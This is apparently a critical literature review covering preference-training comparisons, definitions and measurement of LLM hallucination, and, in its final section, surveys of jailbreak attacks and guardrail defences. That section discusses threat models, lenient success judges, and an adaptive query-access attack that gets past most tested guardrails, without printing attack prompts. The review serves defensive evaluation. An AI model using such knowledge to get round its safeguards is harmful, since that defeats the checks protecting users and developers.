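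The results for the instruct models, which had already had instruction training, should worry a developer more. None of the nine methods improved Mistral's average, and only one improved Llama's, by 0.1 points. Meng and colleagues had found that every method improved every starting model on AlpacaEval 2, so the value of preference training depends heavily on whether the test measures chat or knowledge. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, and a half-point gap between two variants could easily be chance.

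### A controlled study of 20 losses

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, came closer to a neutral comparison. Li implemented 51 training algorithms in one code base and compared 20 losses, including plain DPO, on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li trained the model five times with each loss, with a different random seed each time. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to school maths problems, and the score was the percentage of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems it answered correctly.

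Comparing 19 alternatives with DPO at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.05/19, or 0.0026. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO did best, with 53.9%, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, with 38.2%, was significantly worse.

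Li concluded that developers can safely use plain DPO, because the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and model size a difference of about 50. The second figure is roughly DPO's gain from the smallest model Li tested to the largest, from 34.0% to 83.9%. The largest model is 14 times bigger and costs far more to run, so size isn't really an alternative to a better loss. The one-point figure is hard to find in the results, where the alternatives' averages ranged from 4.1 points above DPO's to 11.5 below, and nine of the 19 differed from it by more than 2.5 points.

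### What the test could detect

DPO's five scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages of five is

2.27 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.44 points

With so few runs and a threshold of 0.0026, a difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to count as significant. A variant that was truly 6 points better than DPO would fail the test about half the time. The true difference would have to be nearly 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which doesn't fit the spread in the paper's table.

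The study rules out very large improvements on this task, but it doesn't show that the variants are equal. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 point to 7, which is too optimistic because ORPO was the best of 19, and the top result among many is usually partly luck. Another variant, AlphaPO, averaged 8 points below DPO, but its scores varied so much that it still counted as no different. More runs would resolve much of this uncertainty with little compute. The 100 runs took about 30 hours on a single processor, and with 20 seeds per loss the test could detect differences of around 2.3 points.

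ORPO may lead because part of its loss is ordinary training on the preferred answer. In a separate comparison, Li found that supervised training on correct answers beat DPO at this size, 54.4% to 49.1%. DPO-Positive, which also supports the preferred answer's probability, came second to ORPO. This evidence is only suggestive, particularly because Li's labels for the variants don't always match those in the surveys. For example, Li's table glosses ODPO as "Online DPO", while Liu and colleagues use "ODPO" for a variant with an offset.

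SimPO may have lost partly because of its settings. Li reports using each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. With those values, the preferred reply's average log probability must exceed the rejected reply's by γ/β = 5, a factor of about 150 per token, to reach the loss's target margin. The ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend require a factor of between 1.2 and 2.1.

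A software fault makes the spread across seeds uncertain. Li discovered that the program feeding data to the model had ignored the random seed, so supposedly different runs were identical. Li fixed this and repeated the main comparisons, and DPO's standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.61 points. In the study of 20 losses, however, 12 still ended training with exactly the same value on every seed. It is unclear why their test scores nevertheless differed.

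### Rankings at different model sizes

Li also trained models of four sizes and found that the ranking changed with size. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while loose scoring takes a number from anywhere in the reply.

| Method | 0.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, strict | 3 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, loose |
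|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO goes from last place to first, which Li calls a complete reversal caused by scale. The result does not hold under loose scoring, where DPO is the best method at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting causes the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size. Formatting also explains the strange drop at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under loose scoring.

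The results for the largest model predate the fix to the random seeds, so each is in effect a single run. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is also only two points. Li trained that model with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, which is some evidence that it didn't cause the reversal.

On other tests the choice of method hardly mattered. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on a set of harder competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, the scores of six methods spanned 0.47 points. None of this involved human preferences, which DPO and its variants were designed to learn from. Li's results are therefore a much better guide to training a small model on maths than to making a chatbot polite or harmless.

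### The turn to rewards from checkable answers

The best method in Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters was a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rather than a relative of DPO, and it solved 58.0% of the problems. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model generates several answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

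In maths or programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. This fits Li's finding that the method did slightly worse than DPO on the smallest model, which solved few problems to begin with. Li also found that the method cost 46 times as much as the offline methods.

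When a program can check a model's answers, training avoids several of the problems that shaped the DPO literature. Developers don't need evaluators or a learned reward model, and the model trains on its own current answers instead of old preference pairs. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that this kind of training could substantially improve a model's reasoning. But a program can't check whether a reply is kind or a refusal reasonable, so developers still need preference data for much of what people want from an assistant.

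The surveys were slow to reflect the change. Two months after R1, Liu and colleagues gave it a few lines among future directions, where they conceded that DPO lacks reinforcement learning's ability to explore. A year after R1, Raheja and Pochhi's main table listed Bradley-Terry as GRPO's preference model. That is accurate when GRPO uses a learned reward model, but not when a program marks answers right or wrong.

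Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* was easier to adapt. Lambert put it online in 2024 and kept revising it until it went into print in 2026. He writes as a practitioner who co-wrote TRL, a widely used software library for this kind of training, and the Zephyr recipe that Meng and colleagues followed for their base models. He also led the 2024 Tülu 3 project, which gave "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" its name, so he had a stake in both the new approach and the old.

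The book covers the whole process, from collecting preferences and training reward models to reinforcement learning, DPO and training reasoning models. It includes only a few of DPO's variants, and Lambert gives no rules for selecting papers and doesn't test rival losses against each other. Liu and colleagues are more useful for looking up an obscure variant. The omissions mostly help newcomers, since there is little evidence that the obscure variants are worth learning.

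Frequent revision let Lambert add material on reasoning while the subject was still new. On a smaller scale, Xiao and colleagues extended their 2024 survey to cover work up to September 2025. But after such revisions, two people who cite the same title may have read different texts, so a reader who wants to check an old judgement has to find the version that contains it.

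## Surveys of hallucination and factuality

Survey authors don't agree on what "hallucination" means, whereas people who survey preference training all mean the same thing by DPO, though they disagree about which algorithm is best. The meaning of "hallucination" changed as researchers moved from summarizing documents to answering open questions, and the "hallucination rates" reported in two papers may measure different things.

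### From summaries to open questions

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Ji, Lee and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reviewed systems that turn a source into new text, such as summarizers and translators. Some of the reviewers had worked on the problem themselves. Nayeon Lee and Pascale Fung co-wrote a method for making language models more factual in the same year.

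Ji and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was originally a positive term for software that adds plausible detail to a blurry image. For text, they define it as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, the document or prompt it should follow. This source faithfulness is separate from factuality, which is agreement with the world, and unrelated to explanation faithfulness in interpretability.

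An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article says the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark about Chinese vaccine trials that the article never mentions. The addition may be true, and Ji and colleagues note that it can be helpful.

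The scheme works well when there is a source, but someone who asks a chatbot about Thomas Edison usually supplies no document. Ji and colleagues had already found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering, where researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. By October 2023, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reported that recent work on LLMs used the term only for false statements and unverifiable inventions, and no longer for true statements missing from the source.

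Huang, Yu and colleagues built a new scheme around this usage in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Most of them worked at the Harbin Institute of Technology, and three worked at Huawei. A journal published the survey in 2025. They define a factuality hallucination as output that conflicts with real-world facts or invents something nobody can verify. One example is a reply claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger".

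The survey's other category, faithfulness hallucination, covers output that departs from the user's instruction, from the supplied context or from itself. In one example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital is Paris. In another, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. The first reply is true but ignores the instruction, and the second contains a division error. Counting both as hallucination makes the survey more complete but makes a single hallucination rate harder to interpret.

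Huang and colleagues also changed Ji and colleagues' definition of extrinsic hallucination while restating it. Their introduction keeps the original definition, output that the source cannot confirm. Their definitions section requires that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can confirm the output, which excludes true additions that anyone could look up.

### One summary and one answer under both schemes

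Suppose a local newspaper reports, "The council opened a new footbridge in May. It is the town's first bridge." The second sentence is false, because a flood destroyed an earlier bridge in 1950. A model summarizes the report as "The council opened the town's first bridge in June, at a cost of £2 million." The bridge did cost £2 million, but the report doesn't mention the cost.

Another user, who supplies no article, asks who designed the bridge. The model names Ada Marsh, but the designer was Tom Reed.

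| Claim | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in June | Intrinsic | Unfaithful to the context, and also factually wrong |
| It cost £2 million | Extrinsic | Not a factuality error; unfaithful only if any addition counts |
| It is the town's first bridge | Not a hallucination | Factually wrong |
| Ada Marsh designed it | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Factually wrong |

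The schemes differ most clearly on the "first bridge" claim. The claim is false, but the summary repeats its source accurately, which is all that Ji and colleagues require. The June error shows that Huang and colleagues' two categories overlap. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) adds that a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic, so readers cannot translate one scheme into the other by matching category names.

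Papers differ on whether naming the wrong designer is an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites Ji and colleagues for the distinction but uses "intrinsic" to mean contradicting the user's prompt. By that definition, the Ada Marsh answer is extrinsic because it contradicts external reality.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts some true statements as factual hallucinations if nothing in the training data supports them. By that standard a lucky guess is a hallucination, and users who can't see the training data can't identify it as one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for the field to adopt a single taxonomy. Authors would probably help more by stating whether they compared the output with a document, the world or the training data, because summarizers and chatbots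 fail in different ways.

### Audits of the definition

Several teams have checked how researchers use the word "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) describes a search of databases including MEDLINE, Scopus and the ACM's library for papers that define "AI hallucination", excluding unrelated senses such as auditory hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that a similar search of 14 databases found no consistent usage.

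In 2024, Venkit and others examined 103 publications on natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarizes their main findings as that definitions have drifted and that researchers define hallucination differently from how affected users experience it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on practitioners' views to show that the share of papers defining the term at all has fallen steadily since 2021. The term's meanings were multiplying over the same period.

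Kim and colleagues also audited every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, 91 in all. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as different from estimating a model's uncertainty. They then surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty separate, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, but it suggests that many authors know about the problem and still publish papers that have it.

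Even a written definition leaves room for disagreement. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), which describes a competition on detecting hallucinations, reports that people disagreed about which outputs qualified and concludes that hallucination is a matter of degree.

### Whether to keep the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" to mean a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports another objection, from philosophy, that a model is indifferent to the truth rather than mistaken about what it sees. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that hallucinated text, like a psychiatric hallucination, seems real and is hard to spot.

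"Confabulation" is the main alternative to "hallucination". Clinicians use it for false stories that patients tell to fill gaps in their memory, with no intention to deceive. The term suits an invented citation well, but not a summary that changes May to June, because the correct month was in the prompt. Adopting it wouldn't end the ambiguity either. The organisers of the 2024 competition write of "confabulatory behavior" in text generators generally, while Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist however someone phrases the question.

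The term "error" avoids the psychiatric associations of "hallucination", and Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of errors. But "error" also covers misspellings, and it doesn't convey that the output looks believable.

Keeping the word "hallucination" is the most practical choice because dictionaries already include it and reviewers use it to find papers. Kim and colleagues selected papers by that word, and much of the search behind *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) used terms such as "LLM hallucination" in four academic databases. Papers that used a new term instead would be harder for such reviewers to find.

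### How surveys organise causes and remedies

Ji and colleagues say the main data-related cause of hallucination is a mismatch between sources and the texts that models are trained to produce from them. Some researchers built large datasets by automatically pairing tables with sentences from elsewhere. If a sentence contains facts that its table lacks, a model trained on the pair learns to add unsupported details. The survey groups remedies by task and by whether they change the data or the model. Its summary table lists who worked on what, which helps readers find methods, but it has no scores for comparing them.

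Huang and colleagues group the causes of hallucination by whether they arise from data, training or inference, when the model generates text. They match remedies to those causes and present this as an advantage over earlier surveys. The grouping doesn't show which causes produce the most errors, and a remedy can help whatever the cause. Abstention, in which the model outputs "I don't know", prevents a false answer whether the fact was missing from the training data or random sampling would have produced the wrong word. Verification can also help in both cases. A common version is to ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

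Huang and colleagues examine retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, more critically than any other remedy. They devote a section to its failures, since systems that use it still hallucinate. Retrieval partly turns a problem of factuality back into one of faithfulness to sources, because the model can now contradict the documents it is given. The older scheme is therefore useful again for systems that search the web.

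Most shared tests of these methods come from outside the surveys. In the 2024 competition, the best detectors still misclassified one item in six, and on the most ambiguous items they did no better than guessing. Access to a model's internal parameters gave entrants little advantage.

Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods on two models, Gemma and Llama, after sorting the models' mistakes. To sort them, they asked each question in 30 versions with different wording, instructions and settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original mistake a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know it was Noah. If no version produced the right answer and the model never expressed doubt, they called the mistake a confabulation.

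Remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were hard to correct even with outside information. Detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident mistakes. This is a serious weakness, because readers can already see the uncertainty in an answer that begins "I'm not sure".

The sorting has two problems. First, a model may give a confident false answer to the original question and never get it right, but admit doubt under one rephrasing. Kim and colleagues don't count this as a hallucination, though the user who asked the original question would. Second, lucky guesses can look like knowledge. A model that picked a birth month at random would be right at least once in 30 independent tries about 93% of the time. Answers to similar questions aren't independent, but for typical semantic illusions only about 17% of Gemma's rephrasings and 13%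 of Llama's seem to have produced the right answer, so luck may explain some of these illusions.

### Kalai and colleagues' alternative explanation

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because tests reward guessing. They think long lists of causes obscure this simpler explanation. One survey they cite lists at least nine factors, from overconfidence to randomness in choosing words.

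The statistical part concerns the base model, before any training as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can double as a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid, by checking whether it gives them a high enough probability. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining tends to keep small. For a question about a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier mislabels 10% of a balanced set of statements, the model's error rate is at least 0.2 − 2/364, or about 19.5%, less δ.

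For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recovers an earlier result from Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other mistakes have causes unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it processes in chunks of letters, while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

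Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give it no reason to. Suppose its best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. The average score for answering becomes

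p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so below the threshold abstaining is the better choice.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models each answer 60 correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40. The other guesses and gets a quarter of them right, finishing with 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty per error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
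|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |

At a threshold of 0.2 the guesser deserves to win, because its guesses are right 25% of the time. The ideal model would change its behaviour with the threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. (Their 2025 text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

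Some national exams have penalised wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, and that existing tests should adopt it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the programming test SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". A separate hallucination test will have little effect if every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing.

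Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and they attribute much of the problem to leaderboards. But a company decides how to train its own models and could start penalizing confident errors now. Its models might then score lower on public tests, which gives the company a commercial reason to let them keep guessing but isn't a technical obstacle.

### Replies to the scoring argument

Two months later, the review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeated the argument and named eight of the same ten benchmarks. It cites a 2023 paper for their scoring rules, although one of the benchmarks, Omni-MATH, didn't appear until 2024.

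In May 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the original paper under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call their proposal "open rubric" evaluation. The new title makes a narrower and more defensible claim than the old one, which seemed to offer a full explanation of hallucination.

Some evidence suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Hu, Tong and colleagues, combines questions about scientists who are easy to confuse with probes of the relevant facts. It finds that models can hallucinate because of biased inference, not only because they lack knowledge. Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions suggest the same. A penalty would do little for a model that mixes up two scientists with 95% confidence, because its confidence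 would be too high for it to abstain.

The proposal also needs models whose confidence matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Human approval of confident answers, which Casper and colleagues discussed, may make calibration worse.

Models also do not automatically learn to follow a stated threshold. Wu and others trained models to do so and, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), reported that the models failed to learn distinct behaviour for different targets. The 2026 paper proposes a new training method to fix this, but the claim that it works comes from the method's developers.

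A related dispute is whether hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says it is not, because models can abstain. This is true but not very reassuring, because Kalai and colleagues' own example of a model that never hallucinates answers a fixed list of questions, does sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. A useful measure therefore has to report how often a model abstains as well as how often it is wrong.

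### Measurements in 2026

The blog Live in the Future reports results for three 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Each model had an accuracy of about 57%, but the hallucination rates were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The developers of all three models have since announced newer ones.

The blog's figure of 1.51 confident false answers from GPT-5.5 for every correct one is impossible, because if 57% of the answers are correct, at most 43% can be wrong. The 86% must be a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Then, out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave 57 right answers and about 37 wrong ones, or 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. The accuracy figures for the other two models are approximate and match their scores on a different index, so they may be mistaken. If they are roughly right, the three models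 answer about the same share of questions correctly but differ greatly in how often they guess, which a table of accuracy scores would not show.

Academic evidence about everyday use is even harder to turn into a rate. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified about 300 papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics that contained hallucinated references. All had passed peer review by specialists in language technology. The proportion of affected papers was high in areas such as LLM efficiency and AI agents, while interpretability had a fairly large number of cases but a lower proportion. Nobody knows how many references the papers' authors produced with an LLM and then checked, so the count doesn't show how often the models got a reference wrong.

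## Surveys of jailbreaks and adversarial robustness

Researchers who study jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a chosen judge counts as having broken a defence. The rate depends on what the attacker was able to do and how the judge defined success, which can differ between papers. A table comparing these rates can therefore be misleading even if the reviewer copied every number correctly.

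### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence should withstand, including the attacker's goal, access and budget. The goal might be to get any reply that breaks the developer's rules, or a correct answer to one dangerous question. An attacker with query access can only send inputs and read the replies, while one with the model's weights can study its internals and perhaps change them. The budget is how many queries, how much computing power or how many hours of skilled work the attacker can use.

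The number of attempts an attacker is allowed can greatly change the measured success rate, even against the same defence. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but an attacker with 50 independent attempts succeeds at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50).

Attack success rates belong in the same table only when the attackers' goal, access and budget match. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a top success rate of 35% on Llama 2 for one attack that requires reading the weights, and elsewhere a 95% chance of harmful output from models that attackers had retrained. The second method would look far better in a shared table, but an attacker who can retrain a model can undo its safety training directly, so the comparison shows only that more access makes an attack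 easier.

### What a judge counts as success

Suppose a model with some defence refuses 40 of 100 jailbreak attempts and replies to the other 60, but only 20 of the replies contain usable harmful content. The rest are vague, wrong or irrelevant. A lenient judge that counts every non-refusal gives a success rate of 60%, while a strict judge that counts only usable content gives 20%. The choice of judge can also change which defence ranks higher. If a second defence lets through 40 replies, 30 of them usable, it ranks above the first under the lenient judge and below it under the strict one.

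Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that lenient judging was common. They tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They then built their own judge, StrongREJECT, which gives each reply a score of

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but is moderately specific (0.5) and unconvincing (0.25) scores 0.375, while a judge that checks only for refusals would count it as a complete success.

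To test the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak and treated the median as correct. One of the rival judges was a classifier from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. The table shows how far above or below the human ratings each judge scored on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking.

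| Judge | Average over- or underestimate | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a scoring prompt | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| *HarmBench* classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by an LLM | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The negative correlation in the first row is a worse problem than the inflated scores. The jailbreaks that looked strongest in a search for refusal phrases tended to be the ones people found least harmful. Souly and colleagues explain that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A reviewer therefore can't correct for a lenient judge by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

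Souly and colleagues were testing their own judge, StrongREJECT, and the *HarmBench* classifier did nearly as well. Much of the good judges' advantage came from recognizing harmless replies, and even the best judges were poor at measuring how harmful the other replies were. On replies that people rated above zero, StrongREJECT was off by 0.196 on average and the plain GPT-4 prompt by 0.212, a difference well within the margin of error.

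The human ratings are also limited because Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the replies easier to rate and avoided publishing dangerous information, but it leaves open whether a judge can recognize a working answer to a question only an expert could check.

*HarmBench* proposes a standard test because earlier evaluations were narrow, hard to compare and short of reliable metrics. It reports results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) praises the benchmark's clear threat model and says its classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. That comparison means little without the instructions GPT-4 received, because GPT-4 did far worse than the classifier with one of the prompts that Souly and colleagues tested.

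*HarmBench* also introduced its own defence and reported record robustness against one attack that uses the model's weights. A shared benchmark makes it harder for developers to choose easy test conditions, but the comparison isn't neutral when the benchmark's builders are also testing their own method.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

Before LLMs, researchers spent years trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. The problem was unusually well defined. In a common threat model, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a small amount, ε, and succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. Even so, other researchers soon broke most of the published defences.

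The developers had usually tested their defences with existing attacks designed for older defences. Some defences only stopped those attacks from working properly and left the classifier as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knew how such a defence worked could get round it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) draws on this experience to advise developers on testing their defences. Several of its nine authors had broken other people's defences, and Aleksander Mądry had helped develop one of the strongest. Its central rule is that developers should assume the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small replaceable secret, such as a cryptographic key. They should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence.

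Random testing can't replace adversarial testing, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The paper includes a long checklist, and several items would help someone reviewing the literature:

- An attack should succeed more often as its budget grows, and eventually every time. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.
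- When researchers try several attacks, they should count an input as broken if any of them works, instead of averaging the attacks' success rates.
- Before comparing a new defence with an older one, they should check that nobody has broken the older one.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and Mądry's defence, among the strongest then known, did not pass them all. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey about self-driving cars, summarized the advice within three months.

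### Two surveys of jailbreak defences

Yi and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reviewed attacks and defences together. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) focuses on guardrails, which are safeguards added around a model to detect and block jailbreaks, and classifies 45 of them.

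| | Yi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they sort attacks | By access to the model | By how the attacker produces the input |
| How they sort defences | By whether the defence acts on the prompt or the model | By six properties, such as when the guardrail acts and what access it needs |
| Evidence about defences | Results from other papers | Their own tests of nine guardrails against nine attacks |
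| Definition of success | Describe several and adopt none | A score of 5 out of 5 from GPT-4o |

Yi and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model, which is helpful because access is part of the threat model. Their scheme for defences is less consistent. They say it separates defences that modify the protected model from those that don't, but three of their five kinds of "model-level" defence don't change the model's weights. One of the three is a separate model that filters the output, which Wang and colleagues would call a guardrail.

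Yi and colleagues also drew a diagram that links defences to the attacks they work against. They based these links on experiments in other papers and did not rerun any. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak, but the diagram doesn't show which judge or threat model each link relies on.

Wang and colleagues tested their nine guardrails in 13 configurations on two open models. On the smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the nine attacks had an average success rate of 23.7% without a guardrail. With a guardrail, the average ranged from 13.5% to 30.3%, and two configurations did worse than no guardrail.

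SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of a prompt and compares the replies, came last. Yi and colleagues had described this family of defences as the mainstream approach. But the result depends on one attack, which succeeded 22.7% of the time on the unprotected model and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Without that attack, the average attack success rate would be 23.0% with SmoothLLM, slightly better than the unprotected model's 23.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM works only against a narrow range of attacks. That doesn't explain why adding SmoothLLM would nearly quadruple an attack's success rate, so the set-up may have been faulty.

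The averages also obscure how little most guardrails did against one attack, which needs only query access and adapts to the model's replies. It succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and more than 90% of the time with 11 of the 13 guardrail configurations. GuardReasoner had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5%, but this attack still succeeded against it 92% of the time. The other eight attacks succeeded against GuardReasoner only 3.7% of the time on average, compared with 15.2% against the unprotected model.

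Real attackers can choose whichever method works. Carlini and colleagues count an input as broken if any attack succeeds. By that rule, GuardReasoner would fail on at least 92% of the requests used in the adaptive attack. Gradient Cuff, a guardrail that ranked fourth on average, did best against that attack but still failed 64% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' leaderboard gave equal weight to five measures covering security, delay, memory use and false alarms. The GuardReasoner configuration with the best average came last because it was slow and needed a lot of memory. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first although it passed about 60% of the attacks as safe, many of which still failed because Llama 3 refused them. Wang and colleagues say the right choice depends on the user's needs, which is a good reason to read the separate measures instead of the combined rank.

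Five of the six authors had developed SelfDefend, one of the guardrails they tested. One version came third on the leaderboard, and the other blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts in one test, more than any rival. The comparison isn't neutral, but others can check it because the team reported both results and released their code.

### Whether robustness is harder to study in LLMs

Six years after the 2019 advice, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field's problems had become worse, and that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure in LLMs than in image classifiers. Javier Rando, who had also co-written the 2023 review of RLHF, and Nicholas Carlini worked at Anthropic, while their two co-authors worked at ETH Zurich.

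For images, researchers could specify exactly which changes an attacker was allowed to make and check whether the label changed. Text has no natural limit of this kind, and researchers have no formal definition of a harmful reply. Software is also worse at finding text attacks than at finding pixel changes that fool a model, so the strongest attacks often come from human experts. A defence that passes automated tests may therefore not have been tested against the strongest attacks.

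Measurement has problems beyond lenient judges. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful replies, so an ineffective defence can get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. Rando and colleagues find many of the same difficulties in related areas, including machine unlearning.

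Rando and colleagues also respond to several objections, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from artificial exercises to real threats. They reply that researchers who can't solve small, precise problems have little hope of solving large, vague ones. They want each paper to state whether it studies a real security threat or a scientific question, because the two need different evidence. The same distinction would be useful for sorting papers in a survey.

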